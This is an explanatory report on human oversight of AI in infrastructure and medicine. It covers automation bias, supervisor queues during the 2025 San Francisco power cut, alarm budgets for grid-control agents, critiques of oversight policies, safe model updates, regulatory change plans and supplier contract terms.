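People who work with a usually reliable system tend to accept its output without looking for evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be an AI system. Dratsch and colleagues, who published the experiment in *Radiology* in 2023, deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

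Nearly a third of those 40 suggestions were wrong, so the radiologists had many chances to become suspicious. A supervisor has far fewer chances when the component is wrong only once in 1,000 decisions.

Explaining a system's recommendations does not reliably help people judge them. In a 2021 experiment that EDPS also cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

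Experiments in control rooms are scarcer. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports one in which 92 volunteers handled alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They were split into four groups of 23 with different kinds of support, and one group had an AI system to help with decisions. Most were young engineers from a master's programme, with an average age of 25. Groups of this size can reveal only large differences. If 14 people in one group responded correctly and 18 in another, chance could easily explain the gap. The setting is much closer to infrastructure than mammogram screening is, but the results cannot show how a grid company's experienced staff would behave after years of quiet shifts.

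*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks and in cases where the AI alone was more accurate than the person.

A supervisor can make results worse. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 of 1,000 proposals. The supervisor catches half of those errors but also rejects 2% of the 990 correct proposals, which is about 20. The number of wrong outcomes rises from 10 to about 25. She may still be worth having, because a missed error can destroy the transformer, while an unnecessary rejection wastes some energy. Gaube and colleagues treat outperforming both the person and the AI as the most demanding aim of oversight, and a supervisor who only prevents the worst accidents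 does not have to achieve it.

Later evidence is more encouraging where researchers chose the division of work carefully. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system scored the risk in each mammogram, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers, and reduced the reading work by 44%. The trial shows that sending cases to people by risk can work when someone measures the outcome. It does not contradict the meta-analysis, because it did not test AI working alone.

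### Attention, takeover and loss of skill

People supervising a component that rarely fails may become less likely to notice a failure the longer they watch. In an experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Control rooms offer more variety than a dial, but a supervisor can also wait months rather than minutes for a failure.

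Some human supervisors stop watching the system they are supposed to monitor. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the person supervising it was watching a television programme on her phone. According to EDPS, US accident investigators found that Uber's system did too little to keep its safety drivers attentive.

Even an attentive person needs time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton reported in 2017 that 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control after a prompt from the automated car. The situations were not urgent, but the spread still matters for the time condition, because a car that allows only the average time will leave slower drivers without enough.

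Long reliance on a component may also weaken the skills people need to take over from it. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths, but continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the system with unaided examinations from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

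A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But this was an observational study, so the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. The doctors may also have searched less carefully on days without the AI, which would be a problem of habit more than ability. Either problem would worry an operator that expects its staff to take over when the model fails.

Aviation is a closer comparison to the control room. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, gradually removing the automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. If the same holds for a grid supervisor, she will remember how to set the battery's power by hand but may be slow to work out the right setting.

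The percentages from medicine do not apply to infrastructure, because a radiologist judges one still image at a time, while a supervisor follows a changing process, often with help from colleagues and separate alarms. The mechanisms probably do apply, and loss of skill could be worse. Adenomas are common enough that an endoscopist who works without AI practises finding them every day. A grid supervisor may meet a serious overload only once in several years, so nearly all her practice has to come from a simulator. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in a 1983 paper that EDPS quotes, which is that designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks that were too hard to automate.

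### When requests outnumber people

Suppose 20 supervisors answer requests from machines and each request takes 1.5 minutes. Each supervisor can handle 40 requests an hour, or 800 for the whole group. If 1,000 machines each send one request every two hours, 500 arrive per hour and the supervisors are busy 62.5% of the time. If requests arrive at random, the average wait for a supervisor is under a second.

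A manager might reasonably conclude that there are too many supervisors, because thirteen could handle 520 requests an hour with an average wait of only about two and a half minutes.

Now suppose that something affects all the machines at once, and each sends three requests an hour. The 20 supervisors receive 3,000 requests and answer 800, so the queue grows by

3,000 − 800 = 2,200 an hour

After 20 minutes, there are about 730 requests in the queue, and a new one will wait 55 minutes. After an hour, the wait is two and three-quarter hours. If demand then returns to normal, the team has spare capacity for only 300 requests an hour and needs more than seven hours to clear the backlog. The team would have needed 75 supervisors to keep up with the surge.

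Such a long queue can also make answers less useful, because by the time a supervisor reaches a request from an hour ago, the situation it described may no longer exist. The calculation also assumes that machines do not repeat requests while they wait. If they do, the queue grows even faster.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A power cut on a Saturday in December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that their choice is safe. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. In some cases, the delayed answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo then paused the service and directed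 the cars to pull over before returning to their depots in waves.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles as of 17 February 2026, or about one for every 43 vehicles. They answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and the car can reject their advice. If each request takes 1.5 minutes, as assumed earlier, 70 people could answer 2,800 requests an hour, slightly less than one per vehicle.

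That last figure is only an illustration. Waymo has not published how many requests it received during the power cut or how long they went unanswered, and its staffing figure dates from two months later. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often remote workers help their vehicles. All seven refused to say. Without that rate, cities and regulators cannot check whether a company has enough staff for the next power cut.

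The self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The queue arithmetic supports him. Even if each car behaved as designed, the fleet could still block the streets because one cause made many cars request help at once. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving them in a particular order. Remote workers who handle each car separately may not be able to do this, and each request may then take longer when the number of requests is highest.

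Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This reduces the number of requests to remote workers, which helps far more in a surge than a few extra staff would. It also removes some of the human checks that Waymo introduced as a precaution in its early deployment. Whether that is a loss depends on how often a remote worker's answer changed what the car would have done, and Waymo has not published that either.

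Human advice can also introduce errors. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies had said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### A budget for alarms

Operators can also train a component to use their limited attention sparingly. Since 2019, the French transmission company RTE has run a series of contests in which learning agents operate a simulated power grid (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). For the 2021 contest, Marot, Donnot and colleagues added a simulated human operator whom the agent could alert when it had little confidence in its own actions (2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*).

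Each alarm uses 1 point from an attention budget of at most 3 points. The budget recovers by 1.5 points a day while the agent raises no alarms, so regaining the point for one alarm takes 16 hours. An agent that has used up its budget cannot raise an alarm, even if the grid is about to collapse.

An alarm is valid if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, ideally 35 minutes. A later alarm leaves the operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one is too vague to be useful. The agent must also identify which of three regions is in danger, and it loses a third of its marks for naming the wrong one. The agent gets 100 points if the grid survives and −200 if the grid fails without a valid alarm. This alarm score makes up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid makes up the rest.

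About 100 participants entered. The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 simulated weeks. In the 8 weeks that ended in a blackout, the winner gave a valid alarm 5 times and the runner-up 4 times.

The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over the roughly 130 days that it kept the grid running. Of these, 5 or a few more were valid warnings of a blackout. Some of the others may have marked real dangers that the agent then dealt with, but the operator would have had to look into all of them. Judging by the individual scores, only one of the two agents' nine best valid alarms named the right region, while guessing would have got about three right.

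The winner gave no valid warning of three blackouts, and its last alarm came only 10 minutes before each one. Marot and colleagues say that such failures often followed the sudden loss of a major power line. The agents therefore did worst in sudden emergencies, when a human operator would have had the least time to work out the problem alone.

A further test suggests that warnings may become harder to give as agents improve. The researchers attached the same simple alarm rule to an agent that did nothing and to one that took expert corrective action. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long simulations for the passive agent but only 10 for the expert one. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these to 21 and 13. The expert agent solved the obvious problems that made the passive agent fail, such as overloads, so its remaining failures were more complicated.

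The contest involved no real operators. A person's attention does not recover at a fixed rate, and a single false alarm at 4 a.m. may reduce trust more than three at noon. The budget is still a useful design rule because it requires engineers to state how many interruptions a day they expect a supervisor to handle.

### Ben Green's objection, and the reply

Laws and company policies increasingly rely on people to catch the errors of automated systems, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. The policy scholar Ben Green criticized this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies, compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require.

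Green argues that such a rule can be worse than having none. A promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency may adopt one it would otherwise have rejected. When the system does harm, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch the error, while the people who bought or built the system can cite the oversight as a safeguard. Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public could then review both.

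The legal outcome of the Uber crash fits the argument about blame. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge the company, even though investigators had also criticised its design.

The reply is that oversight works under certain conditions, which organisations often fail to provide. EDPS takes four from Sterz and colleagues: a technical means to intervene, the relevant information, the authority for the supervisor to use her own judgement, and intentions that fit the role. EDPS adds enough time for each review, and Gaube and colleagues add skill and an understanding of the situation.

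At least one of these was missing in many well-known failures. Between 2014 and 2019, staff in Polish job centres could formally overrule an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff had targets for the number of notices and often approved them without proper review. The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had controls for overriding the automatic system, but had too little information and training on how it behaved.

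Supervisors' intentions can be a problem even without explicit targets. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A grid supervisor who knows that each manual intervention appears in a monthly cost report is under similar pressure to put the company's interests first.

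These cases fit the reply, but they also fit Green's argument, since each organisation had a nominal safeguard that did not work. A fairer test of the reply is a case in which the conditions were largely met. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had the image in front of them, years of training and full authority to disagree. Even so, the most experienced among them misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong, so good conditions are not enough. However, the MASAI trial, which divided the work by risk and measured the results against the older method, is hard to reconcile with a general claim that people cannot supervise well.

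Green's evidence also comes mainly from decisions about people, such as sentencing and welfare, where the right answer is often unclear. With physical equipment, the operator can usually find out what the right answer was, so Green's burden of proof is easier to meet for a power transformer than for a court. For example, an operator can insert known errors into a realistic simulation without telling the supervisor which proposals are wrong, then count how many she stops before they would have done harm.

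Such a test needs a fair number of errors. A supervisor who catches all 20 in a trial could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The errors also have to be as rare as they are in service, or she will be more alert than usual. This means the trial may take weeks. The operator has to repeat the trial after a major update, because a new model version can make mistakes that she has not learned to recognise. If she misses too many errors, the operator should stop counting her as a safeguard against that kind of error and tighten the component's automatic limits.

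## Updates and continued learning

When engineers correct one line of conventional software, the rest stays the same, so testers can concentrate on whatever depends on that line. Retraining a neural network, however, can change every parameter at once. The new version may do better on most cases and still fail on some that the old version got right, and engineers cannot tell which ones by inspecting the file. Test results and a supervisor's experience therefore apply only to the version they came from. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* likewise concludes that hospitals cannot assume that evidence for one version of a model supports a modified one.

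### From offline test to rollback

Suppose a supplier has retrained the battery model and wants to install it at 1,000 transformer stations. A cautious release has six stages:

1. Engineers test both versions offline, on recorded data that neither version saw in training. The recordings include past faults.
2. The new version runs in shadow mode at live stations. It receives the same inputs as the old version and proposes commands, but only the old version's commands reach the battery.
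3. The new version takes control at a few stations.
4. Engineers compare these stations with others that still run the old version.
5. The remaining stations switch over in batches.
6. If the results cross a limit that the engineers set beforehand, the stations roll back to the old version.

Shadow running works well for a weather-based load forecast, because the forecast does not change the weather. It is less informative for a controller. If the new version of a battery controller would have started discharging at five o'clock but the old one waits until six, the battery is still full at half past five. From then on, the new version is responding to a situation it would not have created.

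A limited release removes that problem, but a small trial rarely catches rare faults. If a new fault appears once in 1,000 station-days, ten stations running for a week have about a 7% chance of showing it, while a hundred stations running for 30 days have a 95% chance. A trial that long makes sense only if the old version is tolerable in the meantime, and it may not be if the update fixes a dangerous fault.

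Engineers should choose most of the trial stations at random, or the trial may end up at well-maintained sites close to the supplier's office. They may also need to add a few unusual sites, such as a ski resort whose load peaks in winter. The comparison should cover the same days at both groups of stations, because a mild week makes any version look good.

Rollback is quick only if each station has kept the old version together with the settings and input format it needs. Settings and input files also need a staged release, since an input file caused Cloudflare's November outage.

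3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2024) describes similar controls for mobile networks. An operator could activate a model gradually, for example only in certain areas or for certain control parameters, and set a minimum performance gain for an update. The management system would report the expected gain beforehand and the achieved gain afterwards, and the operator could suspend or cancel the update. The study is not binding, and these controls help only operators who can refuse a supplier's update. The study also allows for the operator not knowing how the supplier produced the improvement.

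### When a better model makes new mistakes

A minimum gain is an average, and an average can hide new errors. Suppose engineers run both versions on the same 1,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The old and new versions disagree on 110 cases, and the new version is right on 70 of them. If the two were equally good, each would be right on about 55, with a standard deviation of about 5, so this is strong evidence of a real improvement. Engineers who looked only at accuracy would approve the update. But 40 of the new version's 70 errors are new to supervisors who had learned when to distrust the old one.

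The effect of the update depends on how many of the old model's 100 errors the supervisor was catching. If she caught all of them, none got past her before the update. If she keeps checking the same kinds of case afterward, she catches the 30 old errors that remain but misses the 40 new ones. If she caught only half of the old errors, the number she misses rises from 50 to 55 (15 old and 40 new). The update immediately reduces the number of errors she misses only if she had been catching fewer than about 43% of the old ones.

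Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, define a compatibility score for such updates:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example, it is 860/900, or about 0.96. A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

To test whether compatibility matters to people, the researchers paid online workers to judge whether each of 150 objects was defective. A worker could accept an AI's recommendation, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or use a tool that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The AI began with 80% accuracy, so accepting every recommendation would have earned nothing on average. Its errors followed a rule that workers could discover, such as failing on every blue square.

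After 75 objects, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. If the new version failed only on some of the objects the old version had failed on, workers did better than they would have without the update. If it also failed on new kinds of object, they did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn a new pattern of failures.

By the time of the update, each worker had encountered about 15 AI errors. A supervisor who sees one error a week would need 15 weeks to see as many, and a supplier that updates monthly would have replaced the model three times by then. But real models rarely fail according to a rule as simple as "blue squares", so supervisors may never have learned the old pattern very well. In that case, an update would make less of their knowledge obsolete.

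Ordinary retraining can produce a model that fails on many cases the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new models performed better overall, but their compatibility scores, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Few routine updates use 25 times as much data as the version before, so the usual problem is probably smaller.

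The researchers' remedy is to penalise new errors during training:

total loss = L + λ × D

L is the usual measure of error on a case. D equals L if the old version got the case right and is zero otherwise. So with λ = 2, an error on a case that the old version got right counts three times as much as the same error elsewhere. In the experiments, engineers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. Training the new model just to imitate the old one is a worse solution, because the new model also copies the old one's mistakes.

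Later research has mostly refined the training. In 2021, Yan and colleagues called these new errors "negative flips" and reduced them in image classification by using a group of networks as the reference model, without lowering the new model's accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. But a control room using this method would need a separate model for each supervisor and would have to switch models at every shift. Showing supervisors examples of the 40 new errors before the full release would take less work.

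### Encoders and decoders that must match

In mobile networks, updating one model can also make it incompatible with another. For CSI compression, the phone uses an encoder and the base station a matching decoder, often from different suppliers. The compressed report has no meaning outside the code that the two models learned.

Suppose the code consists of two numbers, and a retrained encoder sends them in the opposite order. The encoder works as well as before if the decoder is retrained to match. With the old decoder, a channel direction of (1, 0) comes out as (0, 1), which scores zero on the similarity measure used for channel prediction, even though both models work as their suppliers trained them.

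Training every pair together would solve the problem but is impractical. If five phone suppliers each have four encoder versions in use and three base-station suppliers each have four decoder versions, there are 20 × 12 = 240 possible pairs. Huang and colleagues describe two alternatives that 3GPP considers feasible:

| Approach | What suppliers share | How a phone supplier uses it |
|---|---|---|
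| Standard reference model | A fixed encoder, decoder or both | Trains its encoder with the reference decoder |
| Shared training information | Examples of channels with their codes, or the encoder's parameters with example channels | Trains its encoder to produce matching codes |

With a standard reference, the suppliers in the example would train 32 models instead of 240 pairs. The choice of reference matters because an encoder and a decoder that each work with the reference could still work less well together. Huang and colleagues recommend checking how the reference performs with models of different designs. They also warn that a standard reference restricts suppliers' freedom and can delay better designs until 3GPP updates it.

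In another approach, the base-station supplier trains one decoder on data from several phone suppliers, with an index that identifies the source. This reduces the number of decoders, but a bad update to the shared decoder could affect every supplier's phones at once.

The network uses an associated ID to identify which reference model or dataset each side used. If the IDs match, the encoder and decoder have a common basis, but the pair may still perform poorly. Checking performance requires either the phone or the base station to send extra data, because only the phone knows the true channel and only the base station has the reconstruction.

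Phones do not all update on the same day, so the base station must keep the old decoder while it introduces the new one. Each phone reports its ID, and the base station selects the matching decoder or asks for ordinary channel reports if it has none. If the base station rolls back a faulty new decoder, phones that have already switched to the new encoder must return to the old one or to ordinary reports. The work that 3GPP approved in June 2025 covers pairing, fallback and synchronizing versions between suppliers.

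### Small updates and version numbers

For channel prediction, where only one side uses a model, Huang and colleagues describe updates of a few kilobytes. Low-rank adaptation, a common method, leaves the original parameters alone and adds a small correction:

W_new = W + B × A

If W is a 512 by 512 table of parameters, it contains 262,144 numbers. B can be 512 by 4 and A can be 4 by 512, so together they contain 4,096 numbers, or 1.6% as many. At 16 bits per number, B and A take up about 8 kilobytes.

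A small file can still have large effects because the correction can change every entry in W, so it needs the same tests as a full update. The update package also names the base model it belongs to, since adding the correction to a different version would create a model that nobody has tested.

The network can track a model by its ID and version number, and can check that the file is unaltered using an integrity hash, a short code calculated from the file. For a one-sided model, the phone may need to report only which function it supports, but pairing two models requires explicit identification. The version record should include any small corrections, because otherwise two phones could report the same base version but behave differently. When performance falls, the network can send another correction, restore an earlier model or return to conventional reports.

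### Components that learn in service

An adaptive component often changes without going through any of the stages of a supplier's release. Its actions can also affect the data it learns from, which creates a feedback loop.

A mobile network could use a component that learns how much night-time capacity each cell needs. Suppose a cell normally carries 100 units of traffic, but only 80 during a holiday week. The component learns to predict 80 and switches off the rest of the capacity. When people return, they want 100 units again, but the cell can carry only 80, so the network records 80. The component learns from these records and keeps the capacity at 80 indefinitely.

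Spare capacity can break the loop. If the network always provides 10% more than the forecast, the cell carries 88 units on the first night after the holiday and 96.8 on the second. On the third night, it has capacity for about 106 and carries the full 100. Without that margin, engineers would need other evidence, such as records of slowed connections or occasional nights at full capacity.

Learning can also erase useful knowledge. If a load forecast gives each new day a weight of 2% and scales down the weight of all earlier data to match, then after a six-month summer, the data from before it has less than 3% of the total weight. Neural networks can forget much faster, because the same parameters serve many tasks. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two, and it lost the first skill as it learned the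 second.

Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data or by restricting changes to important parameters. Both methods make the component slower to adapt, including to changes it should learn. Using a separate frozen model for each season avoids this conflict if each season stays similar from year to year.

Before delivery, engineers can test how well an adaptive component works with its initial parameters and how it learns from the data they try. They cannot test the parameters it will learn in use, because those depend on data that does not exist yet. They can, however, require each update to pass a test before it takes effect. For example, the component can train a copy of itself overnight, and software can then compare the copy with the current version on a fixed set of cases. The copy replaces the current version only if it passes.

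With nightly updates, even a good test will eventually make a mistake. If a harmful version passes on 1% of nights, the chance of at least one harmful version passing in a year is 97%. A fixed set of test cases also becomes outdated, so after a lasting change in demand it may reject versions that have adapted correctly. Limits outside the model remain necessary, such as those on the actions of the building controllers that retrained every day.

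Rollback is also harder. If a faulty sensor began corrupting the training data ten nights ago, restoring last night's copy does not help. The operator needs a copy from before the fault, and restoring it discards whatever the component has learned correctly since.

### What regulators allow to change

Regulators usually approve a particular version of a product. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. Regulators have dealt with changing models in different ways:

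| Type of change | FDA | Aviation authorities | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining planned in advance | No new submission if the maker follows an authorised plan | Approval of the new version as a design change | No new assessment if the original one covered it |
| Learning in service | A plan can include automatic updates | Outside the 2024 European guidance | Possible within limits set in advance |
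| New purpose | Generally a new submission | New approval | New assessment |

#### Medical devices in the United States

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer obtain permission for future changes when it first applies to market a device. Congress authorized the plans in law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes and the performance they must achieve. The modification protocol covers the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and release procedure. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks. The current edition, which FDA issued in August 2025, has the same three parts.

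The guidance consists of recommendations, but a manufacturer must follow the plan FDA has authorised for its device. Releasing a retrained model that misses a pass mark would depart from the plan and would probably require a new submission. FDA could treat the product as illegal and seize it. FDA also recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance.

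Another rule limits the effect of many small changes. Manufacturers often obtain clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, they must compare the new device with the version that preceded any changes under that plan, unless FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission.

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has already been updated under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of ill and healthy people, respectively, that the system classifies correctly. Its developers also had to show that it was no worse than the old version for subgroups of patients. These tests are useful but do not count new errors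 case by case. If the 40 new errors in the earlier example were spread evenly over the subgroups, accuracy would rise in every subgroup and the update could still pass.

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found a predetermined change control plan for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72% of these plans disclosed all four elements that the researchers looked for, including how users would learn about changes.

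A second study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. If both counts were right, only 15 plans would remain for 2023 and 2025 together, so the studies probably selected or counted devices differently. By either count, most devices have no plan. Dabek and colleagues see a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not yet been identified. Some manufacturers may not intend to make changes large enough to need a plan.

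Although FDA's guidance covers automatic updates, *AEGIS* reports that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. It also points out that FDA's database of harmful events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because that is not a reportable event. A plan can therefore set strict tests for the next version while the current one slowly gets worse.

Change plans also assume that the manufacturer controls the update process. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* notes that companies running closed models on their own servers often do not disclose how they train and update them. A device maker that relies on such a model may be unable to describe the model's next change in advance.

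#### Learned and learning systems in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates learned systems, which have finished training before use, from learning systems, which continue to change in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that engineers train offline and freeze before approval. A manufacturer can still train a later version on data that an airline collects in flight, but that version needs approval as a design change.

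Freezing a model once it is approved rules out feedback loops and forgetting within that version. It does not prevent drift, so an aircraft may fly with an outdated model while the replacement waits for approval. Freezing is easier to justify for a component that recognises runways, which change slowly, than for one that forecasts traffic. It also means that aviation provides little evidence about whether learning in service would be safe.

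#### Modifications under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider, in this case usually the supplier, did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Retraining the battery model on new load data could therefore go ahead without a new assessment if the provider had planned it. Using the model for voltage control would probably count as a new purpose. An operator that makes a substantial modification itself takes on the provider's duties.

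Article 43(4) applies the exemption to systems that continue to learn if the provider has determined the changes and their effect on performance in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not say how detailed this description must be. "Weekly retraining on new load data" might be enough, or the provider might also have to specify the data sources, pass marks and largest permitted change. The paper identifies the FDA's plans as the most developed model.

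For the high-risk systems that the EU AI Act lists in critical infrastructure, suppliers generally carry out any new assessment themselves, whereas the FDA reviews a change plan before authorising it. The Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were due to apply in August 2027, but the EU has postponed them. Separate EU rules cover self-evolving machinery.

Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It does not prescribe a method or a numerical limit, so if it applied to the mobile network that settled on 80 units, the supplier could argue that a 10% margin was an adequate safeguard. That margin works after a holiday, but it would not reveal the full demand if the network also capped each cell at 90 units to save energy.

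## Access and control between suppliers and operators

Customers blame the grid company for a power cut, even if another firm built the faulty component. But if the grid company bought its transformer battery with a built-in model, its staff may be unable to inspect the model, test a new version, or switch the model off without also losing the use of the battery.

### Who holds what

The table shows common arrangements, although a contract can change any of them.

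| | Model the operator built | Model inside bought equipment | Model on another firm's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Operator | Supplier, sometimes including the operator's own records | The model's developer |
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Operator | On the device, but often locked | The developer or host |
| Logs | Operator | The operator has the commands, the supplier often has the model's inputs and version | Each side keeps its own |
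| Update rights | Operator | Supplier, sometimes with the operator's approval | Host |
| Off switch | Operator | The operator can cut the power, but may need the supplier to disable only the model | The operator can stop using it, and the host can end the service |
| Reports of faults elsewhere | None, unless other operators share them | Supplier, which may have no duty to pass them on | Host, likewise |

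CISA notes that only a system built in-house gives the operator complete control over its design, but few small utilities can build one. With bought equipment, the operator and the supplier each hold part of the logs, which can make faults harder to diagnose. If a battery discharges at the wrong time, engineers need both the operator's log of the command and the supplier's log of the sensor readings behind it to tell whether the cause was a bad forecast or a broken sensor.

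An operator mainly needs to be able to run the supplier's model on cases the operator has recorded. Access to the weights is less important, because reading them reveals little about how the model behaves. The supplier can allow such tests without revealing the weights, for example by lending the operator a second controller.

### Six terms for the contract

CISA's voluntary guidance lists six things that operators should demand from suppliers. It mostly gives only the topic of each demand and leaves the wording to the operator.

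The contract should state what data each AI feature reads, what equipment it can change, whether it learns in service and under what conditions the supplier tested it. A brochure that mentions "intelligent optimisation" does not give a supervisor this information. The supplier must keep disclosing these details after the sale, because a software update can add a learning component to a product that had none.

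CISA also tells operators to request a software bill of materials, a list of the programs and libraries in a product, and to ask where the supplier's models come from and where they are hosted. However, its minimum contents for AI software are the same as for any other software, so a supplier could provide a valid list that says nothing about the training data. For the battery, a more useful list might contain these entries:

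| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Load forecast 4.2, with the correction file of 3 March |
| Integrity hash | A code that staff can compare with the file on the device |
| Origin | Another firm's base model, which the battery supplier retrained |
| Training data | Hourly loads at 60 transformers from 2019 to 2024, none in ski resorts |
| Location | Forecasts run in the battery cabinet, retraining in a data centre abroad |
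| Outside connections | A weather service every hour, the supplier's update server every night |

If someone finds a flaw in the base model, the operator can search its lists for every product that contains that model. This works only if the supplier revises the list with each update.

Notice of known failures is valuable because a supplier can see patterns that a single customer cannot. In the earlier maintenance example, one fleet had too few breakdowns to show clearly that its model had deteriorated. A supplier with 50 such customers would expect 5 missed warnings a month from the healthy model and 15 from the deteriorated one, so it could notice the change within a month or two. CISA wants suppliers to disclose any indication that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Read literally, this covers every wrong forecast, so the contract needs a threshold, such as a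 miss rate above 20% in a month, a deadline for the notice, and an interim measure that the supervisor can take at once.

The supplier can pool results only if customers send them, and strict limits on data use conflict with this. CISA advises operators to set rules for where suppliers store data and how they transmit and encrypt it. It also warns that statistical traces of measurements can remain in a model after training. A clause could allow the supplier to use breakdown records to look for faults but not to train models for other customers. The clause should also cover models already trained on the records, because deleting the records does not remove their influence on the parameters.

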